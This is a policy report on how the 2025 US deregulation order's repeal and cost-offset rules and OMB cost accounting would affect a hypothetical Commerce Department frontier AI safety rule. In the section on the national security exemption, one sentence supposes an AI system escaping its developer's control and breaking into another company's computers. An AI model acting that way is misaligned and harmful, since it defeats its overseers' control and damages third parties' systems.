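# Cost offsets under the 2025 US deregulation order and their effect on a federal frontier AI safety rule

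## What does the 2025 deregulation order demand, and what AI rule could it affect?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", on 31 January 2025 to cut the cost of complying with federal regulations. Under the order, an agency that issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new costs with savings from repeals. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also gives each agency a yearly limit, usually called a regulatory budget, on the total cost of its new rules minus the savings from its repeals.

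The order has no provisions on artificial intelligence, but it could affect a binding federal safety rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such rule exists yet. If an agency issued one, it would be a new regulation with new costs, because developers would have to pay for measures such as testing, security and incident reporting. Unless an exemption applied, the agency would need to find ten regulations to repeal and enough savings to offset those costs. These demands would add to the ordinary rulemaking process, which is described first.

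### How an agency makes a rule

A federal agency can bind private companies only where Congress has authorized it by statute. According to a 2026 commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the administration could not lawfully have required licenses for AI models without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and the courts would have stopped any attempt.

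The nearest precedent for a frontier AI rule is a reporting rule for AI developers proposed in September 2024 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules and notices. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about the industries that support national defence. It covered any company that planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a set size. Such a company would have had to notify BIS every quarter and then answer questions about its safety tests, its security and its control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule would have required companies to report the safety tests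 they ran, but not to run any tests or meet a standard.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency with the authority to make a rule normally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes a final rule that has the force of law. BIS gave the public 30 days to comment.

The White House reviews the more important rules along the way, under an order that President Bill Clinton signed in 1993. Its text, which a policy office in the health department has posted as ASPE's *Executive Order #12866*, sets a norm of at least 60 days for comments. It also allows an agency to propose or adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. The reviewing body is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB. OIRA looks at rules that count as "significant", and a rule can earn that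 label in several ways:

- It may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or do material harm to a sector, to jobs, to competition or to public health and safety.
- It may interfere with what another agency is doing.
- It may materially alter the budgetary impact of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programmes.
- It may raise novel legal or policy issues.

Lawyers call a rule that passes the $100 million mark "economically significant". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points out in its flowchart of the process that the 1993 order never defines that phrase. OIRA reviews both proposed and final rules, so a significant rule normally goes through review twice.

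The BIS proposal was labeled significant even though complying with it would cost little. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the proposal's thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million a year, a hundredth of the economic threshold. BIS doesn't give a reason for the label in the notice, but the likely one is novelty, and almost any federal rule on frontier AI would be novel. A low cost would therefore not keep such a rule from OIRA review.

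An agency can also withdraw a draft rule during review, before the public has seen it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) cited a change on OMB's website, which listed the review as concluded and the rule as withdrawn, with no explanation. The BIS reporting rule rested on President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed.

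### What the deregulation order adds

Eleven days later Trump signed the deregulation order. Its operative text, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), contains four demands that are easy to confuse.

| Section | What the agency must do | When | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal | Whenever it proposes or otherwise issues a new regulation | Where a law prohibits it |
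| 3(b) | Keep the total cost of new regulations, net of repeals, "significantly less than zero" | Fiscal year 2025 | Where a law or the OMB director requires otherwise |
| 3(c) | Offset new costs by eliminating existing costs of at least ten earlier regulations | Whenever a new regulation adds costs | Only as far as the law permits |
| 4(d) | Stay within a cost allowance that the OMB director sets | Every fiscal year from 2026 | Where a law requires the rule or the director approves it in writing |

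Section 3(a) concerns the number of regulations to be repealed and section 3(c) concerns the costs to be offset, and an agency can satisfy one without the other. If a new rule costs $100 million a year, repealing ten paperwork requirements that together cost companies $1 million a year would meet the number but leave $99 million a year to offset. Repealing a single regulation that costs $100 million a year would offset the full cost, but the agency would still need to find nine more to repeal.

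The below-zero target in section 3(b) is the most quoted part of the order, but it matters least for a future AI rule because it applied only to fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. From fiscal year 2026, a cost allowance that OMB sets each year under section 4(d) replaces it. This allowance "may allow an increase or require a reduction in total regulatory cost", so it can make the same rule easy or very hard to issue. Suppose an agency's only new rule in a year costs $100 million. If its allowance is $100 million, it stays within its limit without repealing anything. If the allowance is zero, it needs $100 million in savings, and if the allowance is minus $50 million, it needs $150 million.

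The ten-for-one repeals and the cost offsets continue after fiscal year 2025, and only the below-zero cost target is limited to that year. The heading of section 3, "Regulatory Cap for Fiscal Year 2025", could suggest that all three expire together. But section 4(a) requires agencies to list the offsetting regulations "described in section 3(c)" for fiscal year 2026 and every year after it, and section 6 directs OMB to keep updating its guidance on "the ten-for-one rule".

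It is unclear how the two remaining provisions fit together. A positive allowance would let an agency's total costs rise, but section 3(c) on its face requires an offset for *any* new cost, so it is hard to see what a positive allowance is for. Trump left the details to the OMB director, including how to measure costs, whether savings from another year or another agency can count, and which emergencies justify a waiver. OMB addressed these mainly in Memorandum M-25-20 of 26 March 2025 (the OMB guidance), a set of 43 questions and answers.

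Sections 4(b) and 4(c) add another restriction that gets less attention. The government lists all the regulations that agencies are developing in the Unified Regulatory Agenda. An agency may not issue a regulation that is missing from the latest agenda unless a law requires the regulation or the OMB director has approved it in writing beforehand. Additions to the agenda also need the director's approval unless a law requires them. An agency that wants to respond quickly to a new danger from AI would therefore need OMB's consent to get started.

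The deregulation order's offset requirements do not depend on a rule's benefits. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents $10 billion of damage easily passes the cost-benefit test in Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993. Under the deregulation order, that rule needs the same ten repeals and the same savings as a rule that costs as much but prevents only $101 million of damage. The 1993 order still applies, so an agency has to satisfy both.

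The order revives and enlarges Executive Order 13771, which Trump signed in January 2017 and Biden revoked in January 2021. The new order raises the number of repeals required per new regulation from two to ten, and lowers the limit on first-year net cost from zero to well below zero.

Section 5 defines a regulation very broadly, to include guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies. It excludes regulations that relate to national security and several other functions, as well as anything the OMB director exempts. Section 8 gives outsiders no right to enforce the order in court, so the budget depends on OMB to apply it. The director can relax the budget at nearly every point through exemptions, waivers, written approval or a generous allowance.

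### Frontier AI policy in December 2026

The federal government has so far dealt with frontier AI almost entirely without rules of this kind. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump directed several departments to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

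A voluntary scheme has gaps that a rule would not have. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists three: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also raises the option of federal requirements for testing before release, and several bills in Congress would move toward such requirements.

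How voluntary the scheme is in practice is disputed. The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August 2026 but has not published it. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the advocacy group where he works. His argument rests on a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

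Conner is a critic of the administration, but the facts he reports show that the government could hold back releases by two different companies within one month. They don't establish a standing legal duty, since OpenAI agreed to a request and no published standard specified what it had to do. This difference matters a lot for a regulatory budget, because a request goes through no public comment and nobody publishes an estimate of what it costs the developer. An agency that proposes an open, written rule has to account for its full cost. If anything, the deregulation order gives officials a reason to prefer informal requests.

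In late September 2026, the White House also got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) to sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, accept outside audits, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed federal legislation on the subject.

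A White House task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, now looks after the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. On 3 December it agreed the accord's first deadlines with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

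No agency appears to have proposed a binding safety rule for frontier models in 2026, though agencies have acted on related subjects. On 15 November BIS (2026) released an interim final rule, which an agency issues before considering public comments, to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around restrictions on advanced American chips. That rule is binding, but it governs who may use the chips and sets no requirements for model safety. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on consumer protection. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), it concerns developers who alter their models' outputs to comply with state laws without disclosing the change.

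### The example rule

No agency has proposed a frontier AI safety rule, so there is no official cost estimate to test the deregulation order against. This report therefore uses a hypothetical rule, called the example rule. Under it, the Commerce Department requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Complying costs the developers a total of $100 million a year at 2024 prices, starting in 2028.

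The $100 million figure is the economic threshold in Executive Order 12866, not an estimate of what any real rule would cost. A rule at that level is significant because of its cost alone, whether or not it is novel. If 15 companies, the top of the range that BIS gave in 2024, split the cost equally, each would pay just under $7 million per year. The BIS proposal suggests that a rule that only collected reports might cost a hundredth of the $100 million. A rule that forced developers to delay releases might cost many times more than the full amount.

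Commerce is a natural choice because it wrote the 2024 proposal. A 2028 date leaves time for a proposal, a comment period and two rounds of review. It also falls within Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029, so the deregulation order would still be in force unless he had revoked it.

If no exemption applied, Commerce would first need to get the example rule onto the Unified Regulatory Agenda, with the OMB director's approval. When it published the proposal, it would have to identify ten existing regulations to repeal. It would also need savings to offset the rule's cost of $100 million a year. The final rule would have to fit within Commerce's cost allowance for the fiscal year in which it came out. OMB sets that allowance during the year's budget process and could set it above or below zero.

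## Would the order cover a frontier AI rule, or exempt it as national security?

Commerce would owe ten repeals and $100 million a year in savings for the example rule only if the deregulation order covers the rule and no exemption applies. The order almost certainly covers it, but whether the national security exemption applies is harder to say. OMB has attached a condition to that exemption that a rule issued after public comment can hardly meet, although the order itself contains no such condition. Commerce did not mention the condition when it claimed the exemption for a rule on AI chips in January 2026. A request from either of two senior White House aides would be a simpler route, because the OMB director must then exempt the rule.

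### What counts as a regulatory action

The order's definition of a regulation, in section 5 of the Federal Register text, includes agency statements of "general or particular applicability", so an instruction to a single company counts as one. The definition applies whether or not the agency followed the procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act.

Taken literally, this definition would oblige an agency to find ten repeals every time it sent out a memorandum. The OMB guidance is much narrower. The acting head of OIRA at the time, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, demanded offsets only for what he called a regulatory action, which must pass three tests:

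- It must be final.
- It must be significant under Executive Order 12866, or be a guidance document that meets a nearly identical standard and has gone through OIRA review.
- It must impose total costs greater than zero.

The example rule would pass all three once Commerce issued it in final form. Giving the job to another agency would not take the rule outside the order, because Clark includes independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. He partly excludes one body, the Federal Reserve, which the order covers only when it supervises and regulates financial institutions.

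Only final actions count against an agency's budget, so a proposed rule does not use any of it yet. Section 3(a) still requires the agency to identify ten rules to repeal when it publishes the proposal. Clark expects the agency to issue those repeals and offset the new rule's costs by the end of the fiscal year in which that rule becomes final.

These tests apply only to the repeals and offsets in section 3 of the order. Clark warns that his definitions do not necessarily apply to other sections. A document that needs no offsets may therefore still be a regulation under section 4, and the agency may need the OMB director's approval to put it on the Unified Regulatory Agenda.

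A cheaper AI rule would probably still be significant because of its novelty, as BIS's 2024 reporting proposal apparently was. An agency writing the first binding safety standard for general-purpose AI models would have to settle new questions about its legal authority, which models to cover, and what counts as an adequate test.

OIRA decides whether a rule is significant. Clark instructs agencies to get an explicit ruling from OIRA before they publish, and not to rely on an earlier listing of the rule as minor. OIRA may change its decision late in the process, perhaps because public comments have exposed a new problem. If it first finds a rule significant at the final stage, the agency will generally still owe offsets.

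Some export rules do fall outside the order this way. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its suspension of a rule that applies export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) classes the extension as not significant and therefore not a regulatory action under the deregulation order. But the extension only prolonged an existing pause by two months. OIRA would struggle to describe the first federal safety standard for AI models as not significant.

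OIRA may also exempt a significant rule from some or all of the order's requirements, including offsets, if its costs are trivial, or *de minimis*. Clark's illustration is a rule that OIRA calls significant only because it raises novel issues. The agency expects it to cost $50,000 in present value (all future costs expressed as one sum), spread over many people or firms. The example rule would cost 2,000 times as much in its first year. Even the 2024 reporting proposal, at $1 million a year, would have cost 20 times as much every year. Split equally among 15 companies, that would have been about $67,000 each per year, more than the total cost in Clark's illustration.

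A rule that costs more than $50,000 could still be exempt. Section 5(c) of the order requires the OMB director to exempt rules that impose "minimal costs or burdens on the private sector", and neither the order nor the guidance sets a dollar limit for "minimal". OMB could plausibly apply the word to a reporting rule that costs a few very large companies a total of $1 million a year, but not to one that costs them $100 million.

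### Alternatives to a final rule

Commerce has other ways to influence AI developers, and the budget treats them very differently. The answers marked "probably" in the table are inferences from the definitions, because the OMB guidance does not directly address those instruments.

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Would Commerce owe offsets? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a proposed rule | No | No |
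| Interim final rule | Yes | Yes, if significant and costly, though possibly a year later |
| Guidance document | Not legally | Yes, if significant and costly |
| Administrative order | Yes | Yes, if it works like a significant rule or significant guidance and has costs |
| Voluntary technical standard | No | Probably not |
| Voluntary agreement with companies | No | Probably not |
| Higher fines for breaking an existing duty | Yes | No |

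In an advance notice, an agency asks the public questions before it drafts a proposal. Clark exempts all such preparatory steps from the order. Commerce could use an advance notice to gather evidence on the cost of safety testing and improve a later estimate, but the notice would not make any developer safer.

Clark generally requires offsets for a significant interim final rule, though he may let an agency move them to the following fiscal year. When the agency later issues a permanent version, it needs further offsets only if that version costs more. He treats direct final rules, which agencies use when they expect no objections, similarly.

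Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or what it recommends, and creates no new legal duties. Clark still counts it under the order if it is significant and imposes costs. Memoranda, policy statements, bulletins, advisories and some letters to regulated companies can all qualify, whatever they are called. Even an internal directive to field staff can count if it changes how the agency deals with outsiders. Speeches, press materials and purely scientific research do not count. So Commerce could publish the results of its own tests on a model without having to offset any costs, while a document that recommended the same tests to every developer might be significant guidance. It is debatable whether a recommendation imposes any costs when companies are free to ignore it. Clark must believe that it sometimes does, since otherwise his rule on guidance would apply to almost nothing.

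Agencies can also act by order, addressed to one company or to many. Clark counts an administrative order if it is "functionally equivalent" to a significant rule or significant guidance and has costs. His example is federal public health orders, which can impose binding costs on the public even when they are not rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. An order that made every frontier developer test its models would surely meet this standard. It is less clear whether an order to withhold a single model would. If Commerce used export controls for such an order, as it did against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it might also claim the national security exemption.

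Technical standards are a natural tool for Commerce because its National Institute of Standards and Technology develops voluntary ones. Clark lets agencies claim savings for standard-setting that reduces costs in the United States. An agency that raises costs by matching the standards of a foreign government or an international body may owe offsets. A voluntary domestic standard for testing AI models falls between these cases and would probably need no offsets unless OIRA treated it as significant guidance. A later rule that made the standard compulsory would need full offsets.

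Fines are another option, because Clark lets agencies create or change penalties without offsets. The same answer covers payments that only transfer money between parties. If Congress had already placed a safety duty on developers and let an agency set the penalty, the agency could raise the penalty without using any of its regulatory budget, but it could not create the duty that way. New reporting requirements, or new conditions for a grant, loan or permit, do need offsets if they cost more than a trivial amount.

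The voluntary framework and the companies' accord of 2026 do not clearly fit this scheme. Clark covers agreements between agencies that work like significant rules but does not mention agreements with companies, and a company's promise is not an agency statement. If an agency published a detailed framework and companies felt unable to refuse it, OIRA could in principle treat the document as significant guidance, but nobody outside the government could make it do so.

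These definitions support the view that the budget favours requests and pledges over rules, but this is an inference. No agency appears to have announced that it chose an informal route for this reason, and agencies may prefer informal routes for other reasons, such as speed and not needing a statute. Trump and Clark tried to prevent the most obvious evasion by covering guidance, memoranda and orders, so the budget mainly favours arrangements that leave no agency document to count.

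### The national security exemption

Section 5(a) of the order excludes rules issued "with respect to" national security, homeland security, military, foreign affairs or immigration functions of the United States. The order does not treat an excluded rule as a regulation, so the rule needs no repeals or offsets, does not count against the cost allowance and does not need the order's special approval to enter the agenda. OIRA still reviews the rule under Executive Order 12866 if it is significant.

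In Question 7 of the guidance, Clark adds two conditions for national security and homeland security rules, which can be called the benefit condition and the good-cause condition:

- **Benefit:** The agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's "primary direct benefit".
- **Good cause:** If the agency considers the rule legislative, meaning that it creates binding duties of its own, OIRA and the agency must agree that it qualifies for the good cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act. That exception lets an agency skip public comment where comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

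Commerce could probably draft the example rule to meet the benefit condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department's own chip rule of November 2026, links advanced AI models to weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms. Trump has also put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models the voluntary framework covers. Duties to protect models against theft and to test whether they can help someone build a weapon or attack a network fit these national security concerns well.

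Incident reporting fits the national security exemption less well, because many incidents, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice or helping a fraudster, would have nothing to do with national security. The more of these harms the rule covered, the easier it would be for OIRA to conclude that the rule's main benefit was consumer protection or public safety. Some accidents could be classified either way. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, Commerce could describe the event as a cyberattack or as a product failure.

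Clark allows partial exemptions, so OIRA could exempt the security duties and require offsets for the rest. Commerce might also consider issuing the two parts as separate rules, but Clark discourages agencies from breaking up a coherent rule, and OIRA can penalize them if it thinks they did so to improve their ratio of repeals to new rules.

The good-cause condition is much harder to meet. Suppose Commerce proposes the example rule, takes public comments for 60 days, studies them and issues a final rule. It will have shown that comment was practicable and probably useful, so it could hardly agree with OIRA that the rule qualifies for an exception from the procedure it has just completed. On this reading, Commerce would lose the exemption by consulting the public.

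Commerce could skip the comment period to qualify, but courts generally read the good cause exception narrowly, and any affected company could ask a judge to strike down the rule for lack of comment. Commerce would be risking the rule in court to avoid a budget requirement that only the White House enforces.

The example rule would be a poor candidate for the good cause exception anyway, because its costs don't begin until 2028. If Commerce issued the rule in 2027 and gave developers months to prepare, the department would have trouble explaining why it had no time for 60 days of comments.

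An interim final rule might avoid the problem if the danger were urgent. After a serious incident, Commerce could find good cause, issue the rule at once under the national security exemption and take comments afterwards. Under Clark's answer on interim rules, a permanent version that left the costs unchanged would need no offsets either. The guidance seems to permit this combination, but no agency appears to have tried it for AI safety. It would work only if the finding of good cause held up in court.

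The demand for good cause can also be challenged on the order's own terms. Trump excluded national security rules without any procedural condition. His definition of a regulation applies whether or not an agency followed the Administrative Procedure Act, so it would be odd for an exclusion from that definition to depend on whether the agency had to follow the Act. A comment period also doesn't change a rule's purpose, so a requirement to protect AI models from foreign spies would serve national security just as much if Commerce first asked the public about it.

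The best reply is that Trump left the details to OMB. Section 6(a) directs it to provide guidance on what counts as a rule, "generally and specifically". OMB also has a reason to want a strict test, since agencies could otherwise label rules "national security" when they mainly serve other purposes, but the benefit condition already addresses that risk.

Clark's list of exemptions in Question 36 partly supports both readings. He calls national security rules "expressly exempt", says they qualify for a full exemption, and cites the whole rulemaking section of the Administrative Procedure Act without singling out good cause. But he also refers back to Question 7, whose conditions presumably still apply. In the same list he offers emergency relief for "non-exempt national security matters", a phrase that makes sense only if some national security rules don't qualify for the exemption. The guidance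 as a whole therefore supports the strict reading better, although the order supports the generous one.

### How Commerce and Treasury have handled security rules

Practice so far leans toward the generous reading, though the evidence is thin. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on exports of certain AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. It now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers will not face delays, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm what the chips can do.

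OIRA treated the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) as a significant rule, but the notice claims an exemption from the deregulation order under section 5(a) on the ground that "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security". That wording nearly repeats the benefit condition. The notice's discussion of rulemaking requirements contains no finding of good cause.

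The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export rules from the public comment requirement, so BIS did not need an exception to skip comment. This makes the example hard to explain under the strict reading. OIRA may have privately agreed that the rule would have qualified for the exception, or it may regard a rule as exempt from the order once some other law has freed it from public comment. Either way, the example does not show how OIRA would treat a security rule that had gone through comment.

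The January rule is also a weak precedent because it mainly loosened a restriction, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected it to add only 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. OIRA had little reason to be strict about offsets for a rule that might have counted as deregulation.

The November 2026 chip rule is a closer parallel because it restricts what companies can do. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" across a data centre or a set of linked ones. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so about 570 chips at the top of that range would reach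 the threshold.

The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company that meets certain conditions. It took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Commerce again relied on the 2018 export law to act without seeking public comment first, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), an article for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

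The reasoning for exempting the January rule, if sound, applies at least as strongly to this one. This rule's stated purpose is to keep foreign adversaries from training advanced models on American chips. In its announcement, BIS also described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House.

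Commerce could not easily give the example rule the same legal basis. The 2018 law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate the export and re-export of goods and technology, and their transfer within foreign countries. It does not obviously let BIS require an American company to test a model it offers to American customers. The duty to secure models against theft is closer to export control, which BIS has tried to apply to models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule from the last week of the Biden administration, placed a new export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced that framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights.

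BIS also proposed the 2024 reporting rule for AI developers, but on a different legal basis, the Defense Production Act. It could therefore have made a good case that the rule's main benefit was national security. But BIS asked for public comments, so under the strict reading the rule would have failed the good-cause condition.

The order has never been applied to the BIS proposal, because BIS published it before the order existed and appears never to have finalized it. If Commerce revived and finalized the proposal now, its age would not exempt it, because Clark's guidance requires offsets for final rules that were proposed under Biden. If Commerce formally withdrew the proposal and removed it from the regulatory agenda, the withdrawal might count as one of the ten repeals needed for another rule, but it would provide no cost savings.

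The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) may be a better test of OMB's position. It would require Americans to notify the government of some investments in foreign technology companies and would prohibit others. It would implement a December 2025 law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. In passing that law, Congress declared such restrictions necessary to prevent harm to national security. The existing programme already covers AI and chips.

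Treasury chose to take public comments on its proposal until 7 December 2026. If the final rule is significant and adds costs, it would not qualify for the exemption under the strict reading, even though Congress has described the rule's purpose as national security. If OMB exempts it anyway, Commerce could cite that decision in asking for the same treatment of an AI safety rule.

Commerce could also argue that the rule is exempt because it concerns foreign affairs. Clark's good-cause condition in Question 7 applies only to rules on national security and homeland security, so a foreign affairs rule would not have to meet it. A rule that carried out an agreement with another government on testing AI models might qualify. The example rule fits poorly because it governs how American developers run their own companies. Copying another country's standards would not be enough either, since Clark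 says that agencies may owe offsets when they raise costs in that way.

### Emergencies and requests from White House staff

A rule that fails the national security test can still get emergency relief. Clark allows this for critical health, safety, financial and security matters, and for any "other compelling reason". The relief usually only delays the agency's obligation to offset the rule. The agency can issue the rule before it has identified the required repeals and savings, and OMB can move the obligation to the next fiscal year.

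For the example rule, that delay could mean the offsets never fall due. Suppose Commerce issued the rule as an emergency measure in August 2028, near the end of fiscal year 2028. If OMB moved the obligation to fiscal year 2029, Commerce would have until 30 September 2029 to complete the ten repeals and find the savings. Trump's successor, who takes office in January 2029, could revoke the order before then. If Commerce instead issued the rule in August 2027, the postponed obligation would fall due in September 2028, while Trump was still in office.

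The broadest exemption is in section 5(c) of the order. Under the Federal Register text, the OMB director may exempt any rule or category of rules, and "shall" do so if the White House chief of staff or the deputy chief of staff for policy requests it. The order sets no criteria for such a request, so the rule need not be inexpensive, urgent or related to national security, and it can be exempted whether or not the agency has taken public comments.

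If the president's senior staff wanted the example rule, they could free Commerce from the offsets in a day. The good-cause condition would therefore matter most if they were indifferent or divided, and Commerce had to persuade OIRA on its own. An agency that wants an exemption under Clark's guidance normally has to apply before it sends the rule to OIRA for review, and OIRA can refuse. The order gives the OMB director no power to refuse a request from either of the two aides.

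## How much would the rule cost under the order's accounting?

Unless the example rule were exempt, Commerce would have to offset its cost as calculated under OMB's accounting rules. Those rules convert $100 million a year into a single charge of about $1.09 billion, mainly because they treat the cost as permanent by default. Commerce could argue for a much smaller charge, about $125 million if the rule expired after five years and developers were already paying for most of the safety work. But the charge could exceed $2 billion if OIRA counted the public's losses when a mandatory test delays a new model.

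### How OMB counts costs

Clark sets out most of the method in Questions 24 to 30 of the OMB guidance. A short methods paper, OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, adds the details. Four conventions matter most:

- Agencies state all costs in 2024 dollars, which removes the effect of inflation.
- They discount future costs back to 2024 at 7 percent a year.
- They presume that a rule's costs never end.
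- They leave benefits out of the sum.

Discounting gives less weight to later costs because people would rather pay later than now. At 7 percent, a cost of $107 next year counts the same as a cost of $100 today. The present value is the sum of all the discounted costs. For a constant cost that never ends, it equals the yearly cost divided by 0.07. A cost of $100 million a year therefore has a present value of about $1.43 billion, which is the balance a savings account paying 7 percent would need to yield $100 million every year without running down.

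Multiplying a present value by 0.07 converts it back into a yearly amount. The $211.8 billion in savings that OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports for fiscal year 2025 is a present value, equivalent to about $14.8 billion a year forever.

OIRA explains the purpose of these conventions with an example. One agency issues a permanent regulation that costs companies $200 million a year. Another action delays a reporting requirement by one year, which saves companies $200 million once. The two cancel out in the first year, but companies keep paying for the regulation after that. Under OIRA's method, the regulation's cost has a present value of $2.9 billion, while the one-time saving is equivalent to only $14 million a year. An agency would need about 14 such delays to offset the regulation. This seems right, since otherwise agencies could offset permanent rules by postponing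 old ones for a few months.

The 7 percent rate is more debatable. Circular A-4, OMB's instructions to agencies on estimating costs and benefits, requires results at both 3 and 7 percent for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. OIRA uses only the higher rate here, for simplicity, and argues that the choice matters less when agencies compare costs with savings, because either may come first. The rate does cancel out when a permanent cost and a permanent saving start in the same year, but it matters more when one of them is temporary. OIRA's one-time saving of $200 million is worth $14 million a year at 7 percent but only $6 million at 3 percent. The high rate therefore helps an agency that wants to offset the cost of a permanent rule with temporary savings.

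The discount rate does not follow the market either. OMB updates a separate set of rates every year for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but the March 2026 update excludes regulatory analysis from their use (OMB 2026). OIRA has used 7 percent for regulatory budgets since Trump's first term. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 13771*, written for the 2017 order, has the same conventions and the same $200 million example, with 2016 in place of 2024.

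### What belongs on the cost side

Some effects of a rule could count as either costs or negative benefits, and only costs affect the budget. Clark tells agencies to settle most doubtful cases as they have in the past. His example is a safety regulation that reduces medical bills. If an agency has always treated the lower bills as a benefit, it can't now subtract them from the regulation's cost.

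For an AI rule, avoided losses probably would not reduce the amount Commerce must offset. Suppose the example rule's security requirements prevented thefts that would have cost developers $150 million a year. Developers would be $50 million a year better off, but Commerce would still have to offset the rule's full $100 million cost if it followed the usual practice of counting prevented harm as a benefit. The $150 million would count only in the separate cost-benefit test under Executive Order 12866.

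When an agency repeals a rule, the same conventions give it credit for the costs it removes, with no deduction for the lost protection. According to Clark, the agency can't claim credit for money that companies have already spent, and for a recent rule it generally can't claim more than its original cost estimate.

Costs to the government count as well. Clark notes that a rule may need offsets if it makes federal agencies use more resources. The example rule's $100 million covers only what developers spend. If Commerce also needed $10 million a year for staff to read test results and investigate incidents, the charge would rise by about $109 million. A fee on developers would not remove this cost, because the staff would still spend time on the work.

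### The charge for the example rule

The example rule first imposes costs in 2028, four years after the base year. Following a footnote in the methods paper, OIRA would divide the yearly cost by 1.07 once for each of those years, and then by 0.07 to get the present value:

- $100 million ÷ 1.07^4 = $76.3 million a year
- $76.3 million ÷ 0.07 = about $1.09 billion

Commerce would therefore need savings with a present value of $1.09 billion. A repeal that saved companies $87 million a year from 2026, rather than $100 million, would be enough because OIRA discounts those savings by only two years. Commerce could also give developers more time. If the rule took effect in 2029, the charge would fall by about $71 million, to $1.02 billion.

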